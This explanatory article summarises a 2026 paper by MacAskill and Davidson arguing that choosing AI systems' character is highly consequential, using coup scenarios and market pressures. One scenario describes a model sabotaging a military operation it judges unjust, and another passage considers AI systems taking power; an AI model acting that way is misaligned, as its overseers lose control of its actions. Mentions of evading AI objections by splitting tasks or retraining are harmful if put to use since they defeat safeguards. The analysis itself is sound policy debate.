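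The clearest trace of Dalton's thinking about AI is a footnote in *The importance of AI character*, a March 2026 paper by two of his co-founders, MacAskill and Davidson. They argue that deciding what characters AI systems should have, and getting companies to build them that way, is among the most valuable things anyone can do today. By character they mean stable dispositions, such as honesty or obedience, that shape how an AI system acts in ethically significant situations. They compare AI companies to an employer who decides "who gets hired for the future workforce for all of humanity", and they credit Dalton with this framing in the footnote.

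The comparison works because one model can fill a huge number of jobs. Ordinary employers hire people with consciences, and a bad hire usually affects one post. If AI systems come to do most of the work in armies, ministries and laboratories, a few companies will in effect have filled all those posts by deciding how to train their models. They can also choose from a much wider range of personalities than exists among humans. MacAskill and Davidson think the comparison holds, at least if the transition to AGI (AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work) is fast.

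In one of their scenarios, a general who is planning a coup tells the AI system in charge of building a new regiment to make the regiment loyal only to him and able to break the law. In one version, the AI system obeys the law itself but does as the general asks, because its developers never prohibited it from creating AI systems that break the law. In the other, it recognises the plan, refuses and reports him. The paper cites a real case from 1991, when Soviet coup leaders ordered a special forces unit to storm the Russian White House, its commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. In a largely automated army, whether anyone refuses could depend on a training decision made years earlier at a company where nobody had considered coups.

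MacAskill and Davidson do not conclude that an AI system should always follow its conscience. In another scenario, a model with an exemplary character reasonably judges a military operation unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses its developer of building an ideological weapon, and the military switches to a competitor's model that simply follows instructions. The outcome is better when the model also has clear rules about military work, written with input from both parties and tested in public.

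The paper also covers the possibility that AI systems take power themselves. An AI system with the wrong goals might still cooperate with people if it were very averse to risk, and some good values might survive even in a system that did take over. MacAskill and Davidson say alignment researchers have told them that good character training helps models behave well in new situations, but the paper gives no data.

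### How much choice do the companies have?

The main objection, which MacAskill and Davidson take seriously, is that AI companies are not free to give their AIs whatever character they like. They have to please customers, stay profitable, keep public support and satisfy governments that want military power. This could push them all toward the same very helpful and perhaps flattering AI, or toward products whose character each customer can adjust. Users limit the effect of character further, since somebody who wants to seize power will ignore an AI adviser's objections, or get around them by splitting the job into harmless-looking parts or retraining the model. Humans could also keep control of the big decisions even if they saw very little of what their AI systems did, as the heads of large companies do now.

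MacAskill and Davidson accept that this narrows the choice considerably but think a lot of choice remains. Companies with very different cultures succeed, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already behave differently. During an intelligence explosion, there might be only one or a few leading companies, and too little time for small differences to hurt a company in the market. Users also often do not know exactly what they want. A person who asks an AI system how to vote may be happy with many kinds of answer.

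Their best reply is that constitutional crises are so rare that customers hardly ever see how an AI system behaves in one, which means a company can prepare its model for them at almost no commercial cost. This argument applies well to the general's coup. It is also less speculative than the claim about a few dominant companies, because it would hold even in a crowded market.

Early choices could also last. People do not yet have firm expectations of AI systems, and might come to expect ethical commitments from them or see them as mere tools, depending on which kind they get used to. Companies would then build what people expected, and each generation of models would help develop the next. MacAskill and Davidson call this plausible and point to past swings in opinion on nuclear power and the pesticide DDT. Those swings support the idea that opinion can be shaped, but they also suggest that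 early expectations may not last.

They expect governments to start making demands once AI systems are powerful enough to threaten them. Neither an American government nor China's leaders will want a model that would help overthrow them. The paper therefore recommends agreeing in advance with a broad coalition of those who hold power on how AI systems may behave, ideally in a way that outsiders can verify. MacAskill and Davidson call this "compromise alignment".

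The general could still retrain the model, and then the character the company had chosen would make little difference. The paper's answer is that companies might face public criticism for letting customers remove ethical constraints, and so stop allowing it. That would help only while the general needed a company's cooperation. If models that anyone can download and alter came close to the best ones, he could retrain one himself.
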